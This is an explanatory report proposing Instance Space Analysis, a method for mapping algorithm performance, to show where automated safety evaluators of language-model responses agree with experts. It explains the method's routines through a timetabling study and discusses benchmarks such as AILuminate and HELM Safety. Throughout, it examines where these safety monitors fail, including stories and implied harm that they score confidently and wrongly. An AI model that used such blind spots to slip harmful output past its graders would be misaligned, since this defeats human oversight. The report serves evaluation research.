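# Using Instance Space Analysis to find where automated safety evaluators can be trusted

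## What is the problem, and what does Instance Space Analysis offer?

An average score does not show which problems an algorithm handles well and which it handles badly. Instance Space Analysis (ISA) is a method for testing algorithms that is designed to show this. It describes each test problem by measurable properties, uses those properties to place the problem on a two-dimensional plane, and marks the regions where a given algorithm performs well. ISA grew out of research on optimisation problems such as timetabling and graph colouring. *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing* (Smith-Miles and Muñoz, 2022) gives the full method.

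AI safety testing has a similar gap. A language model usually grades the responses of the model under test, because experts cannot read them all. Developers may know how often this grader agrees with experts overall, but they seldom know which responses it grades reliably.

### Safety benchmarks and their evaluators

A safety benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI system produces harmful output. It has a fixed set of prompts, a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses, and a procedure that turns the judgements into a score. A safety benchmark suite combines several such tests, or covers several kinds of hazard, and reports the results together. In *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry-standard tests of AI systems, calls its AILuminate benchmark a suite.

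*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, privacy, self-harm and specialised advice on health or law. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category. Some prompts ask for harmful content outright. Others add a misleading excuse, such as a claim that the user is an AI safety researcher. The basic score is the percentage of responses that violate the written standard. MLCommons converts this score into a grade from Poor to Excellent.

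The number of responses grows quickly, since every new model has to answer every prompt. *HELM Safety* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combines five existing benchmarks. A typical prompt asks how to make a bomb; a refusal counts as safe and a set of instructions as unsafe. For four of the five benchmarks, the catalogue of Stanford's AIMS lab lists responses from 81 models. *HarmBench* has 400 prompts, *Anthropic Red Team* 995, *XSTest* 450 and *SimpleSafetyTests* 100, which makes 157,545 responses in total. At one minute each, a single reader would need about 2,600 hours to label them once, more than a year of full-time work.

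Most benchmarks therefore rely on an automated evaluator, which is a model or classifier, together with its prompt and settings, that scores responses in place of a person. Many papers call it a judge or an autograder. Some evaluators are purpose-built, like the ensemble of models behind AILuminate, but many are off-the-shelf general models. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, to score all ten of its safety benchmarks. The five benchmarks that *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares also depend on off-the-shelf judges. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls such judges the only way to evaluate safety at scale.

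Ghosh and colleagues write that human evaluation of every response typically gives the best ground truth, but that it does not scale and makes repeatable judgements difficult. To train their evaluator, they had three people label each sampled response and took the majority vote. Some hazards require specialist knowledge. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the consortium brought in specialists in clinical psychiatry for self-harm because an average annotator may not notice what is wrong with a response.

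Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found the same difficulty with an automated evaluator. They built a small benchmark on adolescent mental health, used a language model to label every response, and compared 30 of the labels with an expert's. The labels matched exactly in 77% of cases, and most of the disagreements were over responses where the expert inferred a meaning that the words did not state. With only 30 items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between 59% and 88%, but the errors are still informative because they clustered in one kind of response.

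An expert label is the score that qualified people give an item, which comprises the prompt, the tested model's response and the scoring rule. The item includes the rule because experts who apply different rules can label the same response differently without any of them being wrong. Alloula and colleagues point out that safety judgements have no single correct answer. For example, a request about alcohol may be unacceptable in one country and ordinary in another.

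### What an agreement rate hides

The usual way to validate an evaluator is to compare its scores with human labels on a sample and report how often they match. This single agreement rate doesn't show where the evaluator fails, and evaluators sometimes fail badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents such failures on adversarial prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of error in AILuminate's scores.

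The AILuminate standard, for example, permits a fictional character to say things that the AI system may not say to the user directly, so an evaluator has to distinguish a story about a bank robbery from encouragement to commit one. Suppose that experts label 1,000 responses, of which 816 are direct replies and 184 are stories. The evaluator agrees with the experts on 808 of the direct replies, or 99%, but on only 92 of the stories, or 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Its overall agreement is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. A developer who sees only that overall figure would reasonably expect about one error in ten on stories as well as on direct replies.

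The difference affects which responses a laboratory should have its experts review. If they review 184 responses chosen at random, they will correct about 18 errors. If they review the 184 stories instead, they will correct 92, leaving only 8 errors in the whole set. The overall rate also depends on how often the tested model writes fiction. If the next model answered half of the prompts with fiction, agreement would fall to about 75%, even though the evaluator had not changed. The rate also counts all errors equally, but a missed harm, in which the evaluator passes a response that experts label harmful, is usually worse than a false alarm. Ghosh and colleagues accepted a high rate of false alarms to keep missed harms low.

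Averages hide as much about the tested models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists an average of 0.91 out of 1 on HELM Safety for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored 0.96 or higher on four of the five benchmarks but 0.65 on HarmBench. HarmBench's headline figure is itself an average over very different topics, a practice that Yu and colleagues criticise because it obscures differences in risk.

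Dividing a suite into its named parts helps only if the evaluator's errors are concentrated in some of those parts. In the invented example they are not, because a story can appear under any hazard category. Another option is to let the evaluator flag its own difficult cases. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for small language models, recommends that human experts review the responses that automated scoring marks as ambiguous. This is sensible, but it misses the responses that the evaluator scores confidently and wrongly. More generally, a laboratory needs to know for which items the evaluator's score can replace the expert's.

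### Rice's algorithm selection problem

Computer scientists have studied questions like this since the 1970s. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, Rice (1975) began by observing that several algorithms can often solve the same kind of problem, and that the best one varies from case to case. In *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection*, Smith-Miles (2008) phrases the question as a user would: "Which algorithm is likely to perform best for my problem?"

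Rice's framework has four parts:

- The problem space P contains all the problems of interest. Researchers call a single problem x an instance.
- The feature space F contains measurable properties of instances, so that each instance x has a list of numbers f(x).
- The algorithm space A contains the algorithms on offer.
- The performance space Y contains the results, with y(α, x) standing for how well algorithm α did on instance x.

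To use the framework, a researcher runs every algorithm on a sample of instances and records the features and results. The researcher then trains a statistical model to predict y(α, x) from f(x). For a new instance, the researcher computes its features, which should take little computation, and picks the algorithm with the highest predicted performance without running them all.

The parts carry over to safety evaluation fairly directly. The instances are items, the algorithms are automated evaluators, and performance is agreement with the expert label. In the invented example, a single feature, whether the response is fiction, would be enough to predict where the evaluator fails. Rice's procedure needs one change because it always chooses an algorithm, and a safety laboratory must also be able to reject every available evaluator and send the item to a person.

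### What ISA adds

A prediction model of Rice's kind gives a recommendation for each instance, but it doesn't show how much evidence supports that recommendation or whether the researcher tested anything similar. ISA uses the same data and adds a picture of the whole collection of instances, which Smith-Miles and Muñoz call the instance space.

Instance Space Analysis plots each instance as a point on a plane. The two coordinates are weighted sums of a few selected features, and the method chooses the weights so that features and performance change as steadily as possible across the plane. Instances with similar feature values therefore tend to lie near each other, and a reader can see in which direction problems become harder.

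On this plane ISA draws a footprint for each algorithm, the region where the data support inferring that it performs well. Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe a footprint by its location, area, density (tested instances per unit area) and purity (the share of those instances on which the algorithm performed well). A large footprint with few instances is weak evidence, and so is a dense one with many contradictory results. Even a dense and pure footprint is an inference from past data, so a safety laboratory would want to test the evaluator on new expert labels there before stopping routine expert review. A region that passes this test can be called a trusted region.

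ISA also checks whether the test instances are diverse enough. It estimates an outer boundary for the instances that could exist, using the minimum and maximum of each feature and the correlations between features. Empty areas inside the boundary correspond to kinds of problem that the test set lacks. This would be useful for a safety suite, because an agreement rate doesn't show gaps in the validation sample, such as a lack of long conversations in Korean.

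The No Free Lunch theorems (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) provide a theoretical motive for Instance Space Analysis. They show that no optimisation algorithm beats all others across every possible problem. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr et al., 2020) concludes that claims about performance should name the problems they cover.

### What the averages hid in university timetabling

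Smith-Miles and Muñoz illustrate the method with university timetabling, in which a program must assign courses to rooms and periods with as few conflicts as possible. They compared two strong entries from a 2007 competition. One used simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse timetable to escape a dead end. The other used tabu search, which avoids returning to solutions it has recently tried. The 8,199 instances came from a random generator, a version of that generator adjusted to resemble real universities, and the University of Udine in Italy.

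| Source of instances | Simulated annealing better | Tabu search better | Tied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 475 | 957 | 3,060 | 4,492 |
| Realistic synthetic | 1,613 | 1,442 | 631 | 3,686 |
| Udine | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| All | 2,096 (26%) | 2,409 (29%) | 3,694 (45%) | 8,199 |

Which algorithm wins depends on the mix of test problems. The bottom row shows the algorithms about equal overall, with a slight advantage for tabu search. That advantage comes from the random instances, while the rows above show that simulated annealing does better on the realistic ones. Most of the ties also come from the random generator, with 68% of its instances ending in a tie, compared with 17% of the realistic ones.

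The instance space explained some of this through features of the problems. The procedure kept seven of 32 candidate features, including the number of courses, the extent of conflicts between teachers' classes, and the slack (seats available minus seats required). The two algorithms performed alike when there were many teacher conflicts. When there were few, simulated annealing was best if slack exceeded 400 seats, and tabu search was best if it was between 200 and 400. A timetabler can check these conditions before running either program.

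A selector based on the map picked the best algorithm, or one of two tied for best, on 87.7% of the study's instances. Always using tabu search would have done so on 74.4%, and always using simulated annealing on 70.6%. But the selector barely improved the timetables, because both algorithms were good and choosing the wrong one seldom made much difference. Tabu search alone averaged 949.9 clashes per timetable, the selector averaged 948.9, and a perfect selector would have averaged 948.1. A safety laboratory might benefit more, since an evaluator's error on a single item can let a dangerous response count as safe.

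The part of the map most relevant to safety evaluation may be the area where results were too mixed for ISA to recommend either algorithm with confidence, which includes the space around many of the 21 Udine instances. This is a minor problem in timetabling, because both programs find good solutions there. With an automated evaluator, experts would have to keep reading the cases in such an area.

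### From timetables to safety evaluators

A literature search in December 2026 found no published study that applies ISA to the evaluators of safety benchmarks. Smith-Miles, Muñoz and Neelofar (2020) maintain MATILDA, the online tool for ISA. Its list of applications includes knapsack packing, time series forecasting, software testing and estimating age from photographs of faces, but no safety evaluators. Using ISA for this purpose is therefore a proposal, which has to draw on the general method, existing measurements of evaluators' errors, and experiments that predict those errors by other means.

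Performance and features are both harder to measure for safety evaluators than they were in the timetabling study. A computer can quickly count the conflicts in a timetable, so Smith-Miles and Muñoz could measure performance on all 8,199 instances. To measure an evaluator's performance on a single item, somebody has to pay an expert to label it, which the evaluator was meant to make unnecessary. In timetabling, the feature slack can be calculated from a list of rooms and courses, and its value is the same whichever algorithm runs afterwards. For safety evaluators, deciding whether a response is fiction, or whether its harmful meaning is only implied, requires a judgement about language. At scale, a language model would have to make that judgement, and it could be the same model whose reliability is in question.

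## How does Instance Space Analysis build its map?

Instance Space Analysis starts with a table and ends with regions on a plane. Each row of the table is one instance, and the columns hold its features and the result that each algorithm achieved on it. Smith-Miles and Muñoz pass this table through six routines:

| Routine | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRELIM | All features and results | Labels each result good or not good, limits extreme values, rescales the columns | Good labels and rescaled data |
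| SIFTED | Rescaled data and good labels | Keeps features that correlate with performance, then one from each group of similar features | A short list of features |
| PILOT | Selected features and results | Finds two weighted sums of the features | A position on the plane for each instance |
| CLOISTER | Feature ranges and correlations, PILOT's weights | Projects the extreme combinations of features | A boundary for possible instances |
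| PYTHIA | Positions and good labels | Trains a classifier for each algorithm | A prediction for any point on the plane |
| TRACE | Positions and good labels | Draws polygons around clusters of good instances | Footprints, with area, density and purity |

A safety laboratory could use the same routines on a table of items and evaluators. The timetabling study illustrates each routine, and its table can be downloaded from MATILDA.

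Researchers can run the routines in MATLAB or Python. Muñoz's *InstanceSpace*, the MATLAB toolkit, reached version 0.9.2 in 2026. *instancespace* (Güzel, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package that replicates the MATLAB code and can run routines individually. The team wrote the package partly because MATILDA handles large datasets poorly. The paper includes a worked example, but its short list of stages wrongly describes PILOT as testing algorithms and CLOISTER as grouping instances. The paper's main description agrees with the tutorial by Smith-Miles and Muñoz.

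### PRELIM: deciding what counts as good

PRELIM labels each numerical result as good or not good. The user can set an absolute standard, such as accuracy above 80%, or a relative one, such as a result within 5% of the best algorithm's. For timetabling, Smith-Miles and Muñoz chose the strictest relative standard, under which an algorithm was good on an instance if it left no more conflicts than its rival did, so a tie counted as good for both.

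Smith-Miles and Muñoz call the definition of good performance somewhat arbitrary but very influential. Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023), in *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*, explain that changing the definition can change the features and therefore the axes. They compared six techniques for generating software tests on 1,098 pieces of Java code. They tried counting a technique as good if its code coverage was within 1%, 3% or 5% of the best technique's, and kept 5% because their prediction models made the fewest errors with it. This makes sense if the aim is a clear map, but a safety laboratory should base its standard on how much harm an error could do. A relative standard is also useless for a laboratory with only one evaluator, because that evaluator would always count as good.

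PRELIM then moves any feature value more than five interquartile ranges from the median back to that limit. (The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data.) If responses have a median length of 200 words and an interquartile range of 100, PRELIM treats a response of 5,000 words as one of 700. Neelofar and colleagues explain that the later steps fit straight-line relationships, which a few extreme points can distort.

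The last part of PRELIM makes the columns comparable. It first applies a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each value f with (f^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln f when λ is 0, using the λ that brings the column closest to a bell curve. It then subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. One unit then equals one standard deviation in every column, so slack, which runs into hundreds of seats, doesn't outweigh the number of rooms.

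### SIFTED: from 32 features to seven

SIFTED looks for a small set of features that explain performance without repeating one another. It calculates the Pearson correlation between each feature and each algorithm's results. This number ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. SIFTED discards correlations that are not statistically significant at the 5% level, then keeps each feature whose correlation with at least one algorithm's results is 0.3 or more in either direction. It also keeps the feature most strongly correlated with each algorithm's results, even if that correlation is weaker than 0.3.

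Several of the remaining features may measure nearly the same thing, so SIFTED groups them with k-means clustering. It treats two features as similar when 1 − |ρ| is small, where ρ is the correlation between them. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so the share of seats in use and the share of empty seats would fall into the same group. The user sets the number of groups, with a minimum of three and a default of ten.

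SIFTED chooses one feature from each group by testing combinations. It projects each combination onto a temporary plane with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It then trains random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to predict the good labels from positions on that plane, and keeps the combination with the lowest error. According to PyPI's *Instance Space Analysis*, the documentation page of the Python version, SIFTED tests every combination only if there are fewer than 1,000, and otherwise searches with a genetic algorithm. Ten groups of two features each are enough to exceed that limit, with 1,024 combinations.

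The timetabling study began with three measures of size, two results from a graph-colouring algorithm called DSATUR, 21 measures of the conflicts between courses, and six features specific to timetabling. SIFTED kept all three measures of size but only one of the 21 conflict measures, the average number of teacher conflicts per course. It also kept the average number of rooms that suit a course, slack, and one of the DSATUR results. Researchers must run DSATUR to get that result, but DSATUR is not one of the two algorithms under test.

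SIFTED's correlation test checks features one at a time, so it can miss features that predict errors only in combination. Suppose an evaluator fails on long stories and short direct replies, but does well on short stories and long direct replies. If all four kinds are equally common, neither length nor fiction correlates with its errors, and SIFTED may discard both, although together they predict every error. A researcher who suspects such a pattern can add the combination to the table as a separate feature.

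### PILOT: from seven features to two coordinates

PILOT stands for Projecting Instances with Linearly Observable Trends. It turns the selected features into two coordinates by solving this problem:

minimise ‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², subject to Z = AF

With n instances, m selected features and k algorithms, the symbols mean the following:

- F is the m × n matrix of rescaled features, with one column per instance.
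- Y is the k × n matrix of rescaled results.
- A is a 2 × m matrix of weights that converts features into coordinates.
- Z is the 2 × n matrix of coordinates, so each instance has a position (z₁, z₂).
- B is an m × 2 matrix that estimates the features from the coordinates.
- C is a k × 2 matrix that estimates each algorithm's performance from the coordinates.
- ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix.

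PILOT chooses A, B and C together. The term ‖F − BZ‖² is small when an instance's features can be estimated accurately from its position, and ‖Y − CZ‖² is small when each algorithm's performance can be. Suppose the row of C for one evaluator is (0.5, −0.3). For an instance at position (2, 1), the estimated performance is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. If the measured performance was 0.9, this instance adds (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 to the total that PILOT is designed to reduce.

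The condition Z = AF means that an instance's position depends only on its features. PILOT needs the results in Y to find good weights for A, but researchers can then use A to place a new instance on the map before running any algorithm on it. A safety laboratory could likewise place an item that no expert has labelled.

Because BZ and CZ are linear, PILOT favours maps with steady trends in features and performance. Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues (2017), in *Instance spaces for machine learning classification*, wanted such trends so that a reader could see why an algorithm does well in one area and badly in another. If slack increases and conflicts decrease towards the top of the map, a reader can describe the instances near the top as having high slack and few conflicts. A region would be much harder to describe if features rose and fell irregularly across the map.

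Earlier ISA studies used PCA for the final map, but those maps predicted performance poorly because PCA uses only the features. Muñoz and colleagues compared PCA with PILOT on 235 datasets, using ten classification algorithms and ten features. The total error was 2,040 with PCA's axes, about 9% higher than the 1,866 with PILOT's. Even PILOT's map suited some algorithms much better than others. A linear trend across the plane explained 80% of the variation in the error rate of k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by its most similar examples, but only 37% for quadratic discriminant analysis.

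Muñoz and colleagues also proved that the problem has infinitely many optimal solutions, because rotating or stretching the map and adjusting B and C to match leaves the total error unchanged. PILOT therefore solves the problem 30 times from random starting points and keeps the solution that best preserves distances, so that instances with similar features stay close together. The direction of the axes has no inherent meaning, and two equally good maps of the same data can look different.

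Features usually influence the map more than performance does because they have more rows, and after rescaling every row of F and Y carries about the same weight in the total. Timetabling has seven rows of features and two of results. A laboratory that tested one evaluator with ten features would have ten rows of features and one of results. PILOT might then produce a map that shows clearly how items resemble each other but scatters the evaluator's errors across it.

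For timetabling, PILOT found these weights:

| Feature | Weight in z₁ | Weight in z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| DSATUR result (sum of colours) | −0.98 | 0.30 |
| Teacher conflicts per course | 0.90 | −0.26 |
| Suitable rooms per course | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Number of courses | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Number of lectures | −0.46 | 0.06 |
| Number of rooms | −0.67 | 0.32 |
| Slack | 0.67 | 1.07 |

Consider an instance with slack one standard deviation above average, teacher conflicts one standard deviation below average, and average values for its other features. Its coordinates are z₁ = 0.67 − 0.90 = −0.23 and z₂ = 1.07 + 0.26 = 1.33. It lies above the centre, towards the part of the map where simulated annealing does better than tabu search. Large instances tend to lie on the left, because the numbers of courses, lectures and rooms all have negative weights in z₁. Many other combinations of the seven features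 would give the same two coordinates, so the map loses some information.

### CLOISTER: estimating which instances could exist

The map shows only the instances that the researchers happened to collect, so CLOISTER estimates how far it could extend. It lists every combination with each feature at either its lowest or its highest value, which gives 2⁷ = 128 for seven features. Some are implausible, such as the largest number of courses with the smallest number of lectures. If two features have a strong positive correlation, CLOISTER removes the combinations that pair a high value of one with a low value of the other. If the correlation is strongly negative, it removes those in which both are high or both are low. It then projects the remaining combinations onto the plane with PILOT's weights and draws their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them.

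The lowest and highest values normally come from the collected instances, although researchers can enter theoretical limits where they know them. If no response in a laboratory's sample is longer than 700 words, the boundary will be based on that limit. CLOISTER can therefore show that a sample lacks certain combinations of features, but not that it lacks more extreme values.

Empty areas also affect how much a single success should count. Near the top of their map, Muñoz and colleagues found one isolated dataset on which only J48, a decision-tree method, kept its error rate to 20% or less. Every method, including J48, failed on the nearest other datasets. They concluded that they needed more datasets from that area before calling it a strength of J48. A laboratory should be just as cautious about an evaluator that scored one unusual item correctly.

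### PYTHIA: predicting good performance

PYTHIA trains a support vector machine (SVM) for each algorithm. An SVM is a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups and leaves as wide a gap as it can on either side. Here the groups are the good and not-good instances, and the SVM's only inputs are their two coordinates. It can then predict whether the algorithm will do well at any point on the plane. PYTHIA checks the predictions by cross-validation, repeatedly training the SVM on most of the instances and testing it on the rest. The scores are somewhat optimistic, because SIFTED and PILOT have already used the test instances to choose the features and axes.

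In the timetabling study, the SVM for simulated annealing had a precision of 92.5%, meaning that it was right 92.5% of the time when it predicted good performance. Its recall was 79.6%, the share of instances on which simulated annealing was good that it correctly identified. For tabu search, precision was 91.3% and recall 76.8%. Smith-Miles and Muñoz regard precision as more important than recall for deciding whether to trust a recommendation, and a safety laboratory would have even more reason to do so. At 92.5% precision, the evaluator would still be wrong on 7.5% of the items that the laboratory accepted without expert review.

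If several SVMs predict good performance for an instance, PYTHIA recommends the algorithm whose SVM has the highest precision. If none does, it recommends the algorithm with the best average performance and marks the instance as having no strong algorithm. For safety evaluation, this mark would be more useful than the recommendation.

*Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (2025) tested such predictions on instances from new sources. The maximum clique problem is to find the largest group of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other. Sharman and Hassini built their map from 6,138 networks, using 35 candidate features and five algorithms, and applied it to 34 difficult networks from two other collections. The predicted algorithm was the best for 30 of the 34 (88%), and the best algorithm was among the top two predictions for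 33 (97%). With so few networks, the true success rate of the first choice could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 95%.

### TRACE: drawing footprints

An SVM is trained to be accurate across all instances, so it may miss a small group on which an algorithm behaves unusually. Smith-Miles and Muñoz therefore also draw footprints, using a routine called TRACE. Muñoz and Smith-Miles credit the term "footprint" to Corne and Reynolds (2010) in *Performance Analysis of Continuous Black-Box Optimization Algorithms via Footprints in Instance Space*.

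Suppose that a laboratory has 250 items with expert labels, and its evaluator agreed with the experts on 190 of them, which are called the good items. TRACE first applies DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points lying close together and sets isolated points aside. The minimum number of neighbours needed to form a cluster is one-twentieth of the number of good items, rounded up, but never fewer than three or more than 50, so here it is ten. TRACE then draws an alpha shape around each cluster, which is a polygon that can bend inwards and so fits the points more closely than a convex hull. Together, the polygons form the evaluator's footprint.

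If this footprint has an area of 20% of the map and encloses 80 of the 250 items, it holds 32% of the items in 20% of the space, so its density is 160% of the map's average. If the evaluator was right on 76 of those 80 items, the footprint's purity is 95%.

TRACE draws two footprints for each algorithm. The "good" footprint covers the areas where the algorithm met the standard set in PRELIM, and the "best" footprint covers those where it was the best algorithm, with ties broken at random. Two "best" footprints can overlap, which amounts to a contradiction. TRACE then compares the algorithms' purity within the overlap and removes that area from the footprint of the one with the lower purity. If they are equal, both keep it. The timetabling study produced these figures:

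| Algorithm | Footprint | Area | Density | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Good | 77.3% | 100.5% | 81.5% |
| Simulated annealing | Best | 36.5% | 89.1% | 74.7% |
| Tabu search | Good | 80.2% | 103.7% | 82.1% |
| Tabu search | Best | 29.6% | 116.1% | 73.0% |

### Two definitions of purity

Smith-Miles and Muñoz define purity in two ways. In the text, they define it as the percentage of all good instances that lie inside the footprint. In Algorithm 7, which sets out how TRACE builds a footprint, they calculate it as the percentage of instances inside the footprint that are good. In the example above, there are 190 good items, and the footprint contains 80 items, of which 76 are good. Purity is therefore 40% (76 out of 190) by the first definition and 95% (76 out of 80) by the second.

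The published purities of 74.7% and 73.0% must follow Algorithm 7, not the definition in the text. Multiplying a footprint's area by its density gives the share of all instances it encloses, which is 32.5% for simulated annealing's "best" footprint and 34.4% for tabu search's, so together they enclose at most 67%. Under the text's definition, they would have to enclose at least 73%, because every instance has exactly one best algorithm once TRACE has broken the ties.

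A safety laboratory needs Algorithm 7's definition of purity, so the rest of this report uses it, as do Neelofar and colleagues. Under the other definition, a footprint can score higher just by being larger. In the example, a footprint that covered the whole map would contain all 190 good items and score 100%, even though the evaluator was wrong on 60 of the items inside it.

### Failures inside a footprint

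The "good" footprints in the timetabling study contain many failures. The footprint for simulated annealing encloses about 6,370 instances with a purity of 81.5%, so the algorithm fell short of the standard on nearly 1,200 of them. Since the algorithm was good on 71% of all instances, it was only about 11 percentage points more likely to be good on an instance inside the footprint than on one picked at random. A sample output in *instancespace* contains an even less informative footprint for FFD, a simple method for packing objects into bins. That footprint covers the whole map with a purity of 76.5%.

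These failures remain because they don't affect the polygons TRACE draws for a footprint. Algorithm 7 gives DBSCAN only the good instances. TRACE removes contradictions only where the "best" footprints of competing algorithms overlap. A laboratory with a single evaluator has no competing footprint, so nothing would remove the failures from its "good" footprint. In the example, the four errors among the 80 items would stay inside, and all four could be missed harms.

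Creating an artificial competitor that is right exactly where the evaluator is wrong would help the laboratory very little. In any area where their footprints overlapped, the two purities would add up to 100%, so TRACE would remove the area from the evaluator's footprint only if the evaluator had been wrong on more than half of the items there. An area where the evaluator missed 40% of the harmful responses could still be part of its footprint.

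Some versions of the method set a minimum purity. Muñoz and colleagues built footprints from small triangles and removed every triangle with a purity below 75%. The purity of their "good" footprints ranged from 95.4% to 98.7%, but they used different data and a different standard, so the comparison with timetabling is only rough. The PyPI documentation also describes a minimum purity setting that removes weak sections of a footprint, which Algorithm 7 does not include. A laboratory would need to check what its version of the software does and report the threshold it used.

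Another setting listed on the PyPI page determines whether TRACE draws footprints from the observed results or from PYTHIA's predictions. If TRACE uses predictions, the calculation in Algorithm 7 counts predicted successes instead of real ones. A footprint could then have a purity close to 100% even though the evaluator often disagreed with the experts there. For a safety evaluator, the laboratory should recalculate purity from the expert labels whichever setting it uses.

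A minimum purity or a corrected calculation still relies on the labels used to build the footprint. PYTHIA's check is stricter because it uses cross-validation, which tests each SVM on instances it was not trained on, and TRACE has no such step. For simulated annealing, PYTHIA's precision is 92.5%, higher than the footprint's purity of 81.5%.

### Filling gaps and redrawing the map

Smith-Miles and Muñoz treat the first map as a draft. If it has empty areas, researchers look for new instances or generate them. If an SVM predicts an algorithm's performance poorly, they look for better features. They then rerun the routines, repeating the process until the instances fill the space inside the boundary and the features explain performance well.

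One study examined the maximum flow problem, which asks how much of a commodity a network can carry from one point to another. According to MATILDA's summary, the researchers started with 8,508 instances and generated another 16,893 to fill the sparse areas of the map. They then selected 3,857 of the resulting 25,401 so that common types of instance would not dominate the choice of features and the predictions. A safety benchmark with thousands of similar prompts and only a few unusual ones would need the same kind of selection.

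Adding or removing instances can change the features that SIFTED selects, which can change the axes that PILOT produces. A region on the old map may then have no exact counterpart on the new one. After each revision, a laboratory would have to redraw its evaluator's footprint and repeat any tests that justified trusting it.

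## What are the instances, the algorithms and good performance when an evaluator is under test?

To build an ISA table for an automated evaluator, a laboratory must decide what each row represents, exactly which evaluator it is testing, and when a score counts as good. What counts as good depends on which errors matter most, and the experts who supply the labels may disagree.

### One row for each item

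Each row should represent an item made up of the prompt, the tested model's response and the scoring rule. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar unit, which consists of an output, the instructions for rating it and the permitted ratings. The item has to include the response because one model's response to a prompt can be easy to score and another's hard. If a user asks how to pick a lock, one model may refuse in a single sentence, which almost any evaluator will score correctly. Another may decline, explain how locks work and recommend a locksmith. The evaluator then has to decide whether the explanation amounts to instructions.

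In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had a language model label the responses. For 509 prompts, at least one of the seven responded harmfully, but all seven did so for only 18 of them. The other 491 drew both harmful and harmless responses.

Those figures describe the tested models' behaviour, not an evaluator's errors. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence. It compares an automated evaluator's ratings with those of clinicians on 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, agreement with the clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.92 when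 the chatbot was also GPT-4o but 0.71 when it was Gemini 3, although the simulated users had the same ten profiles. An evaluator might favour its own model's responses, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most often about GPT-4o, so its responses may have been easier to score.

The scoring rule can also turn one response into several items. Bentley and colleagues rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot recognised the risk and whether it directed the user to human care. Their 90 conversations therefore produced 450 items. The five items from one conversation are not independent, so a laboratory should keep them together when it splits its data for training and testing.

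ISA has been applied to individual data points before. Muñoz and colleagues treated each dataset as an instance in their study of classification algorithms. Paiva, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2021) then adapted the method in PyHard, a tool that maps the individual observations in one dataset and relates their difficulty to the performance of several classifiers. A map for safety evaluators would have the same structure, with items as the observations and evaluators as the classifiers.

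### When a map of prompts is enough

A laboratory has the prompts of a new benchmark before it has any responses. It can place those prompts on a map if it built the map from prompt features alone, but the performance figure for each prompt must then be an average over responses:

ȳ(α, p) = (1/M) × [y(α, x₁) + … + y(α, x_M)]

Here α is the evaluator, p is the prompt, and x₁ to x_M are the items formed by M tested models' responses to that prompt. If the evaluator agrees with the experts on five of seven responses, its average for the prompt is 0.71. The average doesn't show which two responses it scored wrongly, so the map cannot justify accepting the evaluator's score for a particular response.

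The averages can still help with planning. A laboratory could book specialists for topics where the evaluator has often failed, or collect extra responses to prompts in sparse areas. Prompts also help predict which responses will be harmful. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts and responses together, then tested them with the responses removed. Four of the five still predicted harmful responses far better than chance. However, more than half of the cases they flagged were safe, and their precision improved when they could read the responses.

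The average also depends on which models wrote the responses. Mishra and colleagues found 43 prompts to which all three models in Google's Gemma family responded harmfully and none of the four other models did. A laboratory that collected responses only from those four would have no harmful responses to these prompts for testing its evaluator. The laboratory should therefore state which tested models a prompt map averages over, and switch to an item map once the new responses arrive.

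### One column for each exact evaluator

In ISA's terms, the algorithm is one exact configuration of the evaluator: its model version, prompt, sampling settings and the threshold that turns a score into a verdict. The model's name alone does not identify it. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, before and after training it further on their own data. Before the training, it caught 45% of the harmful responses, and 17% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Afterwards, the figures were 88% and 75%. These two versions need separate columns in the table.

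Changing an evaluator's prompt also creates a new algorithm. Alloula and colleagues added two to four correctly labelled examples to the prompts of 13 evaluators and measured performance by F1, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. The average F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.71 on a multilingual test set but fell from 0.69 to 0.65 on Sorry-Bench, another safety dataset. An edit that improves an evaluator in one part of the map may therefore make it worse in another.

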